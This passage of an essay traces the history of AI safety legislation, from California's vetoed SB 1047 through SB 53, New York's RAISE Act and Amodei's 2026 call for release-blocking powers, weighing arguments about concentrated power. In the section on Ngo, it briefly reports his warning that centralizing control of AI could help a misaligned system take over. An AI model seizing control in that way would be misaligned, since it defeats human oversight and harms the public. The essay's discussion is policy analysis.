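Calvin said the division was removed because critics worried about "excessive institutional overhead", a complaint more about bureaucracy than about tyranny. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. A leading company therefore helped shape the rules that would apply to it, as critics of regulatory capture would expect. But on the whole its influence weakened the bill, which would have helped smaller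 developers too.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still gave the state considerable power when it passed at the end of August. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have needed outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, and the penalty for a first offense could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

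### Newsom's objections

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

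Newsom didn't mention concentration of power. His main objection even conflicts with that charge, because a law that also covered small models would put more burdens on the companies that critics want to protect.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't give in his public message, which began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The most obvious possibility is Silicon Valley's opposition, which the Los Angeles Times mentioned in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener said the veto meant that companies building this technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

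### The turn to disclosure

After the defeat, advocates could seek a broader coalition or a smaller bill. The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one large AI law. Dean Ball, who supported the veto, quoted him in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* and urged advocates not to do this. He suggested that they work on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately.

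Two weeks later Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, published a joint proposal, TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They still disagreed about SB 1047, but both wanted four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, possibly through a government institute that kept the company anonymous.
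- It would publish the goals and principles it trained its models to follow.
- It would publish its safety case, meaning its argument for why a model won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve it.
- Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection.

Concentrated power was central to Ball and Kokotajlo's case for transparency. They feared that a few companies, and perhaps senior officials, might build world-changing AI without the public's knowledge, which they said would be "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". This is the clearest case in which worries about concentrated power helped shape a proposal, though they were worried about secrecy in the absence of rules. They also argued that transparency had fewer downsides than other regulations and was more likely to win wide support.

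Other supporters saw disclosure as a first step. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether to regulate further. A critic who expects regulation to keep growing would find this concession unconvincing, because disclosure was partly meant to show whether stronger rules were needed.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act gave up

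After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a new approach. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill because she thought it would harm open-source developers and academic research. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and recommended that developers disclose their risks and how they manage them. It also recommended that officials be able to update both the coverage thresholds and the measures used to set them.

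Wiener built SB 53 on this report. New York's legislators started with a bill closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed their RAISE Act only after they agreed to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 in most respects.

| Version | What it dropped | Power left with government |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | The Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty, and civil penalties for violations that cause neither harm nor imminent risk | An agency updates the threshold and regulates auditors; the attorney general can sue and seek a court order |
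| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | The duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the required shutdown ability, and the Board of Frontier Models | The attorney general receives incident reports, seeks penalties and, from 2027, defines which developers are covered |
| SB 53, as enacted | The attorney general's power to redefine coverage, and the yearly outside audits that a committee wanted from 2030 | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general seeks penalties |
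| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and coverage of smaller distilled models | A new state office oversees large developers; the attorney general seeks penalties |

Even the July draft limited the attorney general's discretion. If he decided that smaller or less advanced developers posed a catastrophic risk, he had to report this to the legislature and couldn't extend the law to them himself. In a further concession to people who fear the state, legislators then removed all his power to redefine which developers the law covered, though the experts had advised making the law easy to update.

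People who fear the companies' power got less from SB 53. It doesn't require outside audits, so the public depends mainly on what each developer reports about itself. The state also can't ask a court to stop a release just because the model is unreasonably dangerous. Most of what advocates gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53 was power over the leading companies, which now make more of these decisions alone than they would have under the vetoed bill.

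SB 53 kept one measure that could spread power, a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. It would give startups and researchers access to the resources they need to build large AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended government support for wide access in 2023. But under the July draft, the cluster would start operating only if legislators funded it.

### The return to binding rules

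In January 2026, Amodei was still asking governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". Frazier (2026) praised this restraint in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* and warned that rules favoring incumbents could worsen the concentration of power. By June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release.

He attributed the change mostly to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law written then might have required useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would let outsiders watch the risks develop, and legislators could later write precise rules. Then Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure, and he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here."

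But Amodei also admitted that the earlier measures had "felt like all that was possible". He described policymakers in 2026 as unusually open to action, partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. The evidence and the political opportunity came at the same time, so we can't tell from his essay how much each contributed.

He doesn't list the concentration charge among his reasons for having preferred transparency. It does seem to have influenced his new proposal, because he would limit the power to block models to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favoritism. The drawback is that if an evaluator discovered a fifth kind of catastrophic danger, the agency couldn't block the release until Congress changed the law.

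Anderljung and colleagues had recommended starting with standards and better information for regulators, then enforcing the standards more strictly as the evidence improved. Mandatory testing in 2026 roughly follows that order, so for some advocates it is less of a reversal than it looks.

Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. Yudkowsky and Soares never adopted transparency as a substitute for a ban. So the shift from licenses to disclosure and then to tests partly reflects which advocates had the most influence at the time.

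### Which explanation fits best

The evidence explains Amodei's position fairly well. He raised his worry about rigid rules in his letters on SB 1047, before the veto, so he didn't invent it afterwards to excuse a defeat. He then asked for stronger rules once he thought the danger was clear, which is consistent with his argument.

Wiener and the groups behind his bills probably scaled back their proposals because of political defeat, not because they saw less danger. In August 2024 they thought the risks justified a duty of reasonable care. A year later, Wiener cited "growing evidence" of severe harm in support of SB 53, which required much less. If his view of the danger had determined the strength of his proposals, SB 53 should have been stricter.

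Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. He signed SB 53 even though it kept the same compute threshold and reserved its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. This suggests that liability and the burden on industry mattered more to the outcome than his argument about small models. Even so, business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July draft.

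Criticism about power best explains the narrower changes, including the fixed limit for fine-tuning, the exemptions for small companies and the loss of officials' power to extend the law. Ordinary lobbying over costs could also have produced some of these changes, and opponents often made both arguments together. But criticism about power can't explain why Amodei proposed stronger powers in 2026, when critics were making it as forcefully as ever. It probably had more influence on whom the rules cover and how much discretion officials have than on whether the rules are binding.

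### Ngo's criticism from inside the movement

Ngo thinks advocates should have done more than add exemptions. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he warned that trying to control other people usually backfires, and that each failure tempts worried people to seek more control. Ngo (2025) developed the point in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and includes many safety advocates.

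Ngo argued that AI safety had become influential enough to do serious harm. He compared safety advocates to environmentalists who made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. Safety advocates could similarly slow research into how models work by restricting open-source AI, or hold up useful safety techniques with bureaucracy. They might even help a misaligned system take over by first centralizing control of AI. He told his audience to take such claims about 80% as strongly as he stated them.

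Ngo used "sociopolitical thinking" to mean studying the large forces that move societies before trying to steer them. He divided people who worry about AI into two camps. One fears anarchy, in which small groups gain the power to cause mass harm, and wants central control. The other fears concentrated power and wants decentralization. He leaned toward the second camp but thought both had reasonable concerns, and he worried that they would become as hostile to each other as Democrats and Republicans. One reader objected that the split wasn't so neat, since much of the American left already wants to break up large technology companies.

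Ngo proposed the US Constitution as a model, since it was designed to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He said "an agency that gets to veto or not veto AI deployments" would not be enough, and that the checks have to get stronger as AI becomes more important. He admitted he had no great solutions. He also urged advocates to act virtuously, but the commenter Raemon replied that this isn't guidance anyone can act on.

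The limits that Amodei's 2026 plan places on the agency would partly achieve what Ngo wanted, but they would be part of an ordinary law. Congress could add a fifth risk or remove the list with a single bill, whereas amending the Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.
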